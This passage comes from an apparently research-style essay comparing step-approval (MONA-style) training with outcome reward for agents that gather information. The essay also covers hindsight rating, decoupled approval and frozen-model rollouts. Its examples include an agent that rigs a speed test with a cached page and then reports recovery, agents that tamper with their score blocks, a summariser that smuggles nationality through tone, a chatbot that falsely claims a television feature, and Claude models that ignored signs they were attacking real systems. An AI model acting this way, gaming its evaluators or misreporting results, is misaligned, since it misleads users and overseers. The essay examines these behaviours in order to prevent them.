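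Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The 11.9% is equally weak evidence that learned raters have too little foresight, because the run was so short. Training with the same classifiers for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually learns the task, the hack or neither.

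## Experiments on language models that seek and use observations

An agent in the web shop might restart the server without opening the log, or open the log, see that the disk is full and restart the server anyway. The reply to the critic needs an agent that makes neither mistake. Researchers have tested language models for both, but when they trained the models, they usually scored them on whether the final result was right. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what models can learn to do with observations than of whether a rater's approval could teach them to do it.

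### Exploration in bandit problems

If language models already tended to investigate when they should, a rater would only have to avoid discouraging them. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had this tendency in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). Their main task was a bandit problem with five buttons, where one button pays out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In each round, the model reads the rules and the results of its earlier presses, chooses a button and sees whether it pays out. A run usually lasts 100 rounds. The researchers didn't train the models, so nobody scored their steps.

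To do well, a player sometimes has to press a button that looks worse, because it may turn out to be better. A greedy player tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button pays nothing on its single trial 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of the other four pays on its trial is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. When both happen, the best button's average stays at zero while another button's average stays above zero, so the greedy player never presses the best button again. This alone makes the player abandon the best button in 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, of games. A rater who scored each press by its chance of paying out immediately would train an agent to play this way.

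With a plain prompt, GPT-4 often behaved like the greedy player. In more than 60% of 20 games, each 500 rounds long, it chose the best button only a handful of times and then stopped choosing it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in five ways, for example by hinting that exploration matters or asking the model to reason before answering. The only setup that explored well combined GPT-4 with the hint, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each button's results that an outside program had calculated. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, this setup earned about as much as Thompson sampling. It failed without the summary, so part of the difficulty was in using past results rather than in exploring.

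These models date from 2023, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested language models separately on exploring and on using past results. The models often struggled to choose the best option from past results, and even with help they did worse than a simple linear regression. They were more useful for suggesting what to try when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions. That fits the web shop fairly well, since "read the server log" is a meaningful description, unlike "press button 3". *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that prompting is enough for exploration in some settings, but that others need an explicit bandit algorithm. It also calls for methods that can handle noisy, delayed or partly observable feedback,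 all of which a web shop's agent would face.

### Repairing code after a failed test

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied how models use observations they are given. They gave Llama 3.1 models problems from programming competitions, with up to three attempts at each. If a program failed a small set of public tests, the model received the test results, including any error messages, and used its next attempt to write a new program.

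The researchers compared this arrangement with three independent attempts without feedback, both before and after training. Both conditions allow the same number of programs, so the difference shows how much the model gains from seeing its failures. The table gives the percentage of 165 test problems that the models solved.

| Model | Three independent attempts | Up to three attempts with feedback | Difference |
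|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama (8B), before training | 11.8 | 10.5 | −1.3 |
| Smaller Llama (8B), after training | 9.7 | 16.0 | +6.3 |
| Larger Llama (70B), before training | 26.2 | 27.4 | +1.2 |
| Larger Llama (70B), after training | 30.3 | 40.1 | +9.8 |

Before training, the models gained almost nothing from having the test results in their input. They often submitted the same program again, even though the feedback showed the error. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested but didn't train, did slightly worse with feedback than without. So including a log in an agent's history doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it to improve its next step.

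Gehring and colleagues trained the model on outcome reward. At the end of an episode, the model received 1 if its last program passed all the public and private tests, and −1 otherwise. The only other task reward was a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code. They used PPO without discounting, so the final reward counted in full toward every attempt. The model never saw the private tests, so it could not earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

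To check that the trained models were using the feedback, the researchers replaced it with test results from a faulty program for a different problem. Successful repairs became much rarer. The models also solved a smaller share of problems than with real feedback, and the gap grew as they got more attempts. However, the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly. The models had evidently also learned to try a wider variety of programs, which helps even when the feedback is useless.

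Some of the skill carried over to two easier sets of programming problems. The smaller model's gain from feedback rose from −1.4 to 2.0 points on the first set and from 2.2 to 6.1 on the second. The larger model's gain stayed at 1.8 on the first and rose from 3.3 to 4.6 on the second.

The experiment doesn't show that models need outcome credit to learn to use observations. The test results arrived automatically after each failure, so the model never had to decide whether to look. A developer could teach repair by scoring only the new program that follows the test results, without giving the earlier attempt any credit for it. MONA allows this kind of immediate reward.

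One of the additional experiments comes close to that arrangement. Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model to solve problems in a single attempt, then trained a separate model to repair its programs. The first model received no reward for making its failures easier to repair. It solved 10.9% of the test problems alone and 12.6% with the repair model, while the single model trained on whole episodes solved 16.0%. The 3.4-point difference, or about six problems, might come from giving earlier attempts credit for later success. It might also come from training one model on both jobs, so it is only weak evidence against a myopic method.

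### Why copying corrections was not enough

Training on examples of good repairs, a simpler way to teach a model to use feedback, did not help in an experiment by Gehring and colleagues. They collected episodes in which the larger Llama had ended with a correct program and trained both models to imitate them. With feedback, the larger model then solved 27.2% of the test problems, compared with 27.5% before, and the smaller one solved 10.0%, compared with 10.5%.

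Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why imitation works so poorly. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each competition mathematics problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and had it answer again. The model received no new observation before its second attempt, so the experiment tested whether it could improve on its own earlier text. The table gives the percentage of problems in each category.

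| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating the model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

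With the best imitation method, the model's second answers were 1.8 points more accurate than its first, mostly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected hardly any more wrong answers than the untrained model did. All of these methods relied partly on outcomes, because the researchers used known answers to decide which corrections to imitate.

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first was what they call distribution shift. The model learned to correct the mistakes in its training examples, but its own mistakes changed during training, and it became worse at correcting the new ones. The second was behaviour collapse, in which the model learned to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the correctness of the final answer was also prone to collapse, so replacing imitation with outcome reward didn't solve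 the problem by itself.

The SCoRe method trains the model on its own attempts in two stages. In the first, the model learns to give better second answers while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. An answer checker supplies the reward during training but isn't available afterwards. After training, the second answer was correct 4.4 percentage points more often than the first.

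Step approval should suffer less from distribution shift than imitation does, because the rater scores steps that the current agent has actually taken. Behaviour collapse is a more serious worry. If the agent's first repair is usually good, a second proposal that changes almost nothing will often look good too, and training may strengthen the habit of making almost no changes. A remedy based on SCoRe's bonus would be for the rater to score how much a new proposal improves on the previous one in light of the log, without using the final result. However, the rater would then have to recognise an improvement before anyone tries it.

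### Training agents to search

Search is a more direct test of whether a model can learn to investigate, because the model has to decide when to search and what to ask. *Search-R1* (2025) trained two language models to write search queries while reasoning. After reading the results, the model searched again or answered. Training rewarded the final answer and did not score the queries separately. The models outperformed retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents for the model, by an average of 41% and 20% in relative terms. *ReSearch* (2025) also used reinforcement learning and gave the model no examples of good reasoning steps to imitate.

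A model can thus learn to look things up from reward on its final answers, even if nobody judges the individual queries. For the web shop, the interesting alternative is to score each query. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) did this with a system called ReasonRAG. The researchers compared alternative steps at the same point in a search, such as whether to search at all, which query to write and which evidence to extract. They made 13,000 pairs from these comparisons, each with a better and a worse step, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to prefer the better ones. ReasonRAG outperformed Search-R1 on five sets of questions, although Search-R1 had been trained on 90,000 questions with about 270,000 intermediate steps.

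However, the step scores came from final answers. To score a step, the program continued the search from that point in several simulated runs, compared the resulting answers with the reference answer and gave lower scores to longer routes. Under the definitions used for approval-based training, this is outcome reward on single steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar version of MONA, in which they calculated approval by playing the episode out with a frozen model, and reward hacking returned.

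ReasonRAG shows that a model can learn to search from fairly few comparisons between steps. A rater who could supply equally good comparisons might train a good search agent from similarly few. But the rater would have to predict which query will lead to the answer, whereas ReasonRAG's program could try the queries and check. The two systems also used different training algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scoring single steps.

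#### Information gain as a step score

Researchers have also scored a search by how much it helps the model towards the right answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) follows an earlier method, IGPO, in defining the information gain of a turn as

gainₜ = P(a | everything up to turn t) − P(a | everything up to turn t − 1)

where a is the reference answer and P is the probability that the model itself gives to it. Each search turn earns its gain, and the last turn earns a reward for the final answer. Someone therefore has to know the right answer before any of the searches can receive a score.

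The earlier outage, with a 60% chance of a full disk and a 40% chance of an expired certificate, shows how this score differs from a rater's approval. If the disk is full, a reliable log raises the probability of the true cause from 0.6 to 1, for a gain of 0.4. If the certificate has expired, the gain is 0.6. A rater who doesn't know the cause can't calculate either number for today's outage but can calculate the average:

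0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

So a rater could approve steps based on their expected information gain, provided the rater's probabilities are about right. The expected gain would be the same whatever the log contained. In *A²TGPO*, the gain depends on what the search found, so a sensible query that returns an irrelevant page gets little credit.

Like other short-sighted scores, information gain undervalues a step whose benefit comes later. In the earlier example with two servers, the first check would score zero and the second would get the whole gain of 0.5. Crediting the first check with the total gain over the episode would fix this, but that total is the final probability of the right answer minus the initial one, so the fix would bring back outcome credit.

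Other work from 2026 still relies on reference answers. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) gathers training episodes in a branching tree and limits how many searches the agent may make. The reward for an episode is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) trains a student model on its own searches, which may involve images as well as text, and its training questions also come with reference answers. The loss covers only the words the student writes, and the search results enter as input, so the student learns to respond to the results rather than predict them. Training on step approval can treat observations the same way.

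Reference answers are easy to get for trivia questions, harder to get for a question like why a shop is slow today, and unavailable for open research problems. In the last two cases, a rater's forecast would have to replace the answer key used in these experiments. That may work poorly, because when Zhang and colleagues compared clarifying questions, ratings of single replies were much less useful than labels from simulated conversations.

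### More steps without retraining

A model may also make better use of observations if it gets more opportunities to make them. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) contrasts this with letting a model reason longer before it acts. In the outage, an agent that hasn't seen the log can reason for an hour and still be only 60% sure that the disk is full, but it can find out in one step by reading the log.

The researchers prompted agents that use websites to take more steps, which raised their success rate with no change to their weights. A longer episode let the agents look at another page, go back after a mistake or change the plan. This is evidence for the reply to the critic, because the improvement came from what happened during the episode, without any new training signal. However, the experiment doesn't separate the habits the original model learned from text from those it learned through earlier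 training on results.

The team then trained agents with reinforcement learning, adjusting the maximum episode length as training progressed. That result reflects both longer episodes and learning from reward, so only the prompting experiment is evidence about what observation can do without further training.

With step approval, someone has to score each extra step during training, and a rater who misjudges information has more chances to do so. Such an experiment doesn't show these drawbacks. But once training is over, an agent that already investigates sensibly could be allowed more steps without extra work for the rater.

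### Agents in late 2026

By late 2026, the weak use of feedback that Gehring and colleagues saw in untrained Llama models was no longer typical of the best agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original results showed the length of task doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and shows that some capabilities are still improving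 exponentially. A programmer could hardly finish a long task without running the code and reacting to what it does, and the same is presumably true of an agent. So the best agents must be able to use observations well over long stretches, at least in software.

Models are weaker when success is harder to check. Newsroom America describes one task in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

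The evaluation-design task is especially relevant because an evaluation is a way of gathering information. Its designer has to predict which test will reveal something worth knowing, much as Byrnes's aircraft engineer has to decide what to ask the bolt supplier. The results suggest that models still find it harder to choose a good investigation than to react to a test someone else has written. However, METR's staff judged whole designs, and a model could produce a poor design for many reasons besides misjudging what is informative.

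Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents had learned much of their skill from outcome reward. The pattern could also arise because checkable tasks are easier to practise and measure, or because models learned more about programming from text.

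These agents can do better than any single rater by observing and reacting, which shows that the critic's general claim about agents and information is wrong. But the leading agents learned from outcome reward as well as from text and human judgements. Their success therefore doesn't settle the question about step approval, because we can't tell from it how often they would open the right log if training had never credited that step with the repair that followed.

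Training on outcomes also does not guarantee that an agent will draw the right conclusion from what it sees. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude models doing cybersecurity exercises had disregarded or misread evidence that they were attacking systems on the real internet. Fresh copies of one model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

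### A controlled comparison

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same language model with the same tools, one on step approval and the other on outcome reward. It would also vary the rater's knowledge of the facts separately from their knowledge of plans. None of the experiments above does all of this, but an experiment on a simulated version of the failing service could.

In each episode, the service has one of two faults, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Reading the log identifies the fault and reduces the reward by 0.1. Each fault has two repairs, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 20% of the time. Repairs for one fault never fix the other. The agent may attempt only one repair and earns a reward of 1 if it works. The rater and the agent both read a manual that recommends a repair for each fault.

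The researchers could hide the fact by leaving the fault out of the agent's instructions, so that the agent can learn it only from the log. To hide the value of the plans, they could have the manual recommend the worse repair and swap the two success rates. They could make either change without the other, so there are four conditions. The table shows what an agent would earn if it perfectly learned what its training signal favours, assuming the rater believes the manual and reasons correctly from it.

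| What the rater does not know | Step approval | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The fault | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Which repair is better | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.7 |

When only the fault is unknown, guessing earns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and reading the log first earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The rater can see this, so both agents should learn to read the log. When the manual is also wrong, the rater still expects 0.7 from reading the log and approves of it. The agent then identifies the fault but makes the worse repair for it, earning 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It would have earned slightly more, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, by making the worse repair for the likelier fault without reading the log, because identifying the fault adds only 0.08 when the agent chooses the worse repair, and reading the log subtracts 0.1.

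These numbers follow from the assumptions, and real training would produce different ones. For example, the approval-trained agent might fail to open the log even with a sensible rater, and the outcome-trained agent might not try the better repair often enough to learn that it works. The experiment would measure the size of these differences.

#### Keeping the comparison fair

The approval-trained agent must not receive an immediate reward for a successful repair. MONA permits such rewards, but the agent would then learn from the environment which repair is better, regardless of what its rater thought. The researchers could avoid this by having the agent write a closing report after the repair and rewarding a working service only at that point. The 0.1 penalty for reading the log could remain immediate in both cases.

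The rater should see the agent's whole history but score each step before the environment responds. In the first runs, a program could calculate the scores from the manual, which would show whether training works when approval is as good as the rater's knowledge allows. Replacing the program with a language model and then with people would show how much performance drops when the rater must judge the log's value unaided.

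A language model has already learned from its training text that logs are useful and that deleting files fixes a full disk. The researchers should therefore use invented faults, tools and repairs with meaningless names, so that the model has to learn from the manual and the training signal. They could repeat the experiment with realistic names to measure how much this earlier learning makes up for a poor training signal.

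Step approval also scores every step, while outcome reward may give one score for the whole episode. The step-trained agent could learn faster for that reason alone, as may have happened with ReasonRAG. Both copies should train on the same number of episodes, and the researchers should report how performance changes over time and how many judgements the rater made. A third copy could receive both the outcome reward and the approval scores, with earlier steps getting credit for later scores. Comparing it with the others would help separate the effect of who supplies the score from the effect of how far back the score is credited.

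#### Measuring search and use separately

An agent may fail because it didn't look or because it didn't use what it found, and the final reward alone would not distinguish the two. To test whether the trained agent can use the log, the researchers could sometimes provide it without the agent having to open it. If the agent then makes the right repair but rarely opens the log on its own, its problem is seeking information.

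Experimenters could also swap the log for one from another episode, much as Gehring and colleagues did with test results. Where only the fault is unknown, a log from a random other episode shows the right fault with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The reward of an agent that opens the log and trusts it should fall from 0.7 to about 0.32, since 0.52 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.316. If an agent's reward hardly changes after the swap, the agent wasn't using the log.

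Finally, the researchers could vary the probability p of the more common fault and tell the agent and the rater its value. A guess earns 0.8p on average, so reading the log is worthwhile only when p is below 87.5%. An agent that has learned the value of information should stop reading above that point, but one that has only learned that investigation looks responsible will keep reading at 95%, where reading earns 0.06 less than guessing. It would be more damaging to the reply to the critic if an approval-trained agent guessed at 60% even though its rater scored reading higher, because the reply should work best in that case.

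## When observation turns back into outcome reward

In the comparison proposed above, the rater reads the agent's whole history but scores each step before the environment responds. If the rater waits for the response, that response affects the score of the step that produced it as well as informing the agent's next step. Waiting until the end of the episode can turn step approval into outcome reward.

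The table orders the possibilities by who sees a result and when.

| Who sees a result | What training rewards because of it | Can training reinforce a multi-step hack? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, before its next step | Nothing new | Only if every step looks good to the rater beforehand |
| The rater as well, before judging the next step | Steps that fit the earlier results | As above, but a misleading result can make a bad later step look good |
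| The rater, before judging the step that caused the result | Steps whose immediate results look good | Only the part that pays off immediately |
| The rater, who watches the whole episode before judging any step | Steps that led to an ending the rater likes | Yes, if the ending fools the rater |
| A program, which plays the episode out and scores the ending | Steps that raise the measured result | Yes, whether or not a rater would have approved |

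Suppose the web shop's agent sets the server to send the speed test a stored copy of the home page, which makes the shop look fast without speeding it up for customers. A few steps later, the agent runs the test and reports that the shop has recovered. An honest first step would be to look for slow database queries. These invented scores show how a rater might judge the two steps.

| When the rater scores the step | Store a copy for the speed test | Look for slow queries |
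|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| After the immediate result | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| After the whole episode | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Before the step is taken, the rater sees little use in a special copy for the test. Right after it, the rater sees only a message that the new setting is active, so the score stays at 0.3, while the honest search finds a slow query and its score rises a little. By the end, the shop looks fast in the dishonest episode and only partly repaired in the honest one, so a rater who trusts the speed test now prefers the rigging.

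### Results that inform only later steps

When the rater sees earlier results before judging the next step, the agent gains no incentive to manipulate those results, because the step that produced them already has its score. The theorem by Farquhar and colleagues describes this separation.

Training can still strengthen part of a hack. Once the rigged test shows a fast shop, the rater may give 0.9 to closing the case. The agent then learns to close the case when the test result is good, which is sensible if the test hasn't been rigged. The rater still gives the rigging 0.3, so the agent has no reason to learn the whole sequence unless the rater likes that first step for some other reason.

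### Showing the rater the immediate result

Rohin Shah, who gave the earlier example of an agent booking a restaurant table, recommends going slightly further for agents that operate a computer and showing the rater the immediate consequence of an action before they score it. Shah thinks this is safe and would prevent many silly errors, such as approving a click on "Menu" when the agent needed "Book".

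This seems right for a click, because the new page appears at once and the agent has little opportunity to plot. Under the theorem, a MONA agent can already have an incentive to influence the state that its action directly affects, so showing the rater that state doesn't extend the incentive to later steps.

Scoring a step after seeing its result would also give the agent some feedback on whether its investigations find anything. Suppose two logs look equally promising, but one shows the cause in 60% of outages and the other in 20%. A rater who scores in advance gives both the same score. A rater who reads the log first might give 1 if it shows the cause and 0 otherwise, so the scores average 0.6 and 0.2. Training then teaches the agent to open the better log, even though nobody knew in advance which one it was. This doesn't help with the two servers whose versions have to match, because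 the first check still looks useless after the rater sees its result.

The drawback is that training now favours results that look informative. An agent could prefer commands that print alarming messages, or it could cause the problem it reports, for example by overloading the shop with a heavy load test.

How much the rater sees also depends on where a step ends. After an email, the next response might be a notice that the message was sent, or the supplier's answer two days later. If the rater waits for the answer, training rewards emails that get pleasing answers, even when the emails are misleading. Shah's advice therefore works much better for clicks than for emails.

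#### Training on immediate results in programming

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs by rewarding each attempt only for its immediate result. They collected episodes of up to three attempts and cut them into partial episodes. During training, the model read a partial episode, including the result of a failed test, and wrote one new program. Its reward was the share of hidden tests that this program passed, and earlier attempts got no credit for it.

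With feedback over several attempts, a small DeepSeek model solved 31.7% of problems on a standard benchmark after training, up from 22.7%. A small Qwen model rose from 32.3% to 38.5%. After three rounds of feedback, the Qwen model reached 34.9%, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% for two methods that another team had used to train the same model on whole episodes. The teams used different training problems, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the result makes it less likely that the small advantage Gehring and colleagues found for whole-episode training came from outcome credit.

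Chen and colleagues attribute the success to what they call one-step recoverability. A bad program does limited damage because the model can write a correct one at the next attempt, whatever came before. An agent that has deleted a web shop's only database can't recover this way. The reward was also a real outcome, measured by tests the researchers trusted. Limiting credit to one attempt removed the incentive to set up later rewards, but it would not have protected against bad tests.

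#### Separating the action from the question

A step can also corrupt a score that arrives after it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the agent draw two actions independently from its policy, carry out one, and train only on the supervisor's score for the other. If the action it carries out inflates every score equally, no particular action benefits and the effect cancels out on average. In a simulated 3D task, the agent could change its scores by pushing the blocks that recorded them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Agents trained on approval of the action they had just taken tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the algorithm, and only when they came across the blocks on their way. Decoupling reduced this to 6% and 12%. This protection fails if an action can inflate its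 own score in particular. The experiment also used accurate approval, calculated from the true rewards. Decoupling conflicts with Shah's advice, because the rater can't see the result of an action the agent didn't take.

### Rating after the whole episode

Richard Ngo objected that myopic training prevents people from using an action's medium-term consequences when they judge it. Shah replied that it doesn't have to, because developers can record a whole episode, let the rater watch it, and then collect a separate approval score for each step. The training algorithm still passes no credit between steps. Ngo later called this "semi-myopia".

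Ngo answered that the supervisor would now assign credit instead of the algorithm. Suppose that the first N steps together mislead the supervisor into thinking the resulting situation is excellent. After watching the episode, the supervisor will give all N steps high scores, and training will reinforce them just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Ngo concluded that one cannot claim that myopic training protects against such plans while also defending its performance on the grounds that the rater may watch the whole episode.

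Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over N steps shouldn't let the episode run for N steps before judging it. But reward functions also go wrong in simpler ways, as when an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Shah said a person approving the agent's actions would have stopped this. Shah granted that a person giving rewards would probably have stopped it too, but thinks people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

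The benefit of watching depends on what the rater can understand afterwards. Anyone can see that the boat is going in circles. In the web shop, a rater who checks why the speed test improved will find the stored copy and lower the score for the rigging to zero. Semi-myopia therefore helps remove hacks that look good in advance but obviously bad in retrospect. But it reinforces hacks that still look good in retrospect, which MONA is meant to stop. Ngo similarly concluded that semi-myopia recovers some of the lost performance but is more open to manipulation, and considered it an interesting direction to explore.

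#### Predicting the future can also mislead the rater

Ngo also argued that refusing to look may not protect the supervisor. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, the supervisor reads the propaganda in it and may be persuaded. If it isn't, the supervisor may be unable to judge other plans that depend on details, such as a rocket design whose parts must be approved months before assembly, when the supervisor needs to know which bolts it will require. Ngo expects engineering to require more precise predictions than persuasion does.

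One commenter replied that a dangerous plan would need many nearly independent approval judgements to fit together. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't independent if the supervisor scores every action by the same expected outcome.

Ngo's argument is weaker for steps that gather information. To approve of reading a log, a rater needs to know roughly what the log might show and whether the agent could act on each finding. The rater doesn't need to predict the log's exact text or the agent's later explanations, and can judge each later step when the agent proposes it. This doesn't help with a long plan whose first step is useful only if the agent carries out every later step as intended.

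### A frozen model finishes the episode

Developers could measure how a step turns out instead of having the rater forecast it. They would save a copy of the model, let the copy finish the episode from that step, and use the final result as the step's approval. The copy never changes, so the agent being trained can't gradually develop a private code with it, as it might with its own later steps.

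Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment, where the agent summarises an application and the designers don't want nationality to affect the decision. A frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the application. The researchers used their evaluation of this decision as the approval for the summary. In the comparison, a language model rated the summary instead. Both versions used myopic training.

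The unwanted behaviour returned with the frozen model. The agent quickly learned to express an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the tone influenced the frozen model's decision. Changing only the applicant's nationality affected the decision in this setup, but not with approval from the language-model rater.

The agent learned to exploit the frozen model's existing tendency to reject applications that sounded doubtful, so the two models didn't need to agree on a code. Preventing an agent from coordinating with its future self is therefore not enough, and training also has to avoid rewarding it for steering whoever acts next.

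The earlier theorem about experts requires approval to equal what an expert would achieve after taking over, and a rollout is the most direct way to measure that. But in the loan task, the reward the designers wrote favours using nationality, so more accurate approval makes the agent better at something they don't want.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

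| Source of the approval | What it permits or risks |
|---|---|
| The rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Very safe, but it excludes plans the rater could not carry out |
| The rater predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Still quite safe, and it allows plans the rater can judge but not execute |
| The rater asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack will produce it |
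| The rater finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the approval | The agent may nudge the rater into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly ordinary reinforcement learning, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in reality and the rater calculates the usual credit | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

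The researchers say their main experiments use the second method, which they usually recommend. They regard the frozen-model experiment as an example of nudging whoever finishes the task.

Prediction markets show that training can reinforce a hack before anyone observes an outcome. In the loan task, traders might notice the hint about nationality in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The rater would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high, and training would reinforce the hack. In the web shop, a model that forecasts only the final speed-test result could have the same effect, because it would give the stored copy a high score for raising that result.

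A forecast is therefore safer if the rater can follow the reasons for it. The rater can object to a stronger predictor's forecast if it includes a reason, such as "this will work because the test will receive a stored copy", but a number alone gives the rater nothing specific to dispute. The same problem applies to Shah's suggestion, discussed earlier, that a rater with help from AI models could be stronger than the agent, because those models may leave out something the rater needs to know.

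The order of the list is based mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Farquhar and colleagues tested only some of the methods and left it to others to measure the trade-off between safety and performance in a realistic setting.

### The case for letting raters see consequences

A rater who can't see any consequences has to rely on expectations, which an agent can manipulate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a serious problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. They propose showing the rater a simulated outcome before the rating is given.

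Suppose a chatbot helps someone buy a television. Let s be the television's actual features, b(s) the buyer's beliefs about them after the conversation, P(s) a simulator's probabilities, and U(s) the value of the purchase. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

foresight = Σₛ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight = Σₛ P(s) · U(s)

The chatbot can raise the first number by changing what the buyer believes. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying one with a 10% chance of meeting the buyer's requirement is worth −0.8 on average. If the chatbot convinces the buyer that the chance is 90%, it can get a rating of 0.8 for the same advice. It can't raise the second number this way, because the simulator's beliefs about the television, which may be wrong, don't depend on what the chatbot told the buyer.

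#### The shopping experiments

In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, with some features marked as unknown. A language model played the customer, who couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. It chose a product or none, and compared pairs of conversations. It judged them immediately after the decision in the ordinary version, but in the hindsight version it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

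They measured the real value of a decision separately. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product counted as the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value fell below zero. One trained model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required, although neither did. The model trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

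The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
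| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first. The large difference between them became clear only from the result, so judging from the conversation alone failed badly here.

#### MONA's answer

Farquhar and colleagues respond that scoring by hindsight addresses a single-step problem, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, but makes multi-step hacks more likely. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep scoring by foresight and find other ways to help raters detect bad single steps.

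The loan and shopping experiments have almost the same structure. A model writes a text, someone else reads it and makes a decision, and the result of that decision determines the score. The main difference is whether the result measures what the designers want. Liang and colleagues could calculate the value of a purchase from the customer's requirement, so rewarding a better result also rewarded better advice. In the loan task, rewarding the measured result encouraged discrimination.

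The shopping experiments also don't show that the evaluator needed to see consequences. The customer's main difficulty was not knowing whether the television had 8K resolution. A separate rater who could read the feature list would have noticed the false claim before the purchase. Approval-based training in the web shop requires this kind of rater, who can read the same log as the agent. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when the missing information doesn't exist yet, such as whether a customer will still like the television after a month.

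Liang and colleagues also note that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Multi-step hacks are hardest to notice in those cases, and a rater's foresight is worst. A developer may reasonably prefer hindsight for shopping advice and foresight for an agent with access to a company's servers, because a mistake in the reward would do much more damage in the second case.

### Optimisation without training

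An agent can also optimise for a score without any change to its weights, if it sees the score during an episode, tries again and keeps whatever raises it. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement its designers wanted. The risk comes from the agent's ability to adjust to what it observes, which the reply to the critic also depends on.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied reward hacking with college application essays. One copy of a language model scored each essay and gave advice, and another copy rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this five times, starting from 23 essays written by people. Three human annotators per essay then graded every version with the same marking guide.

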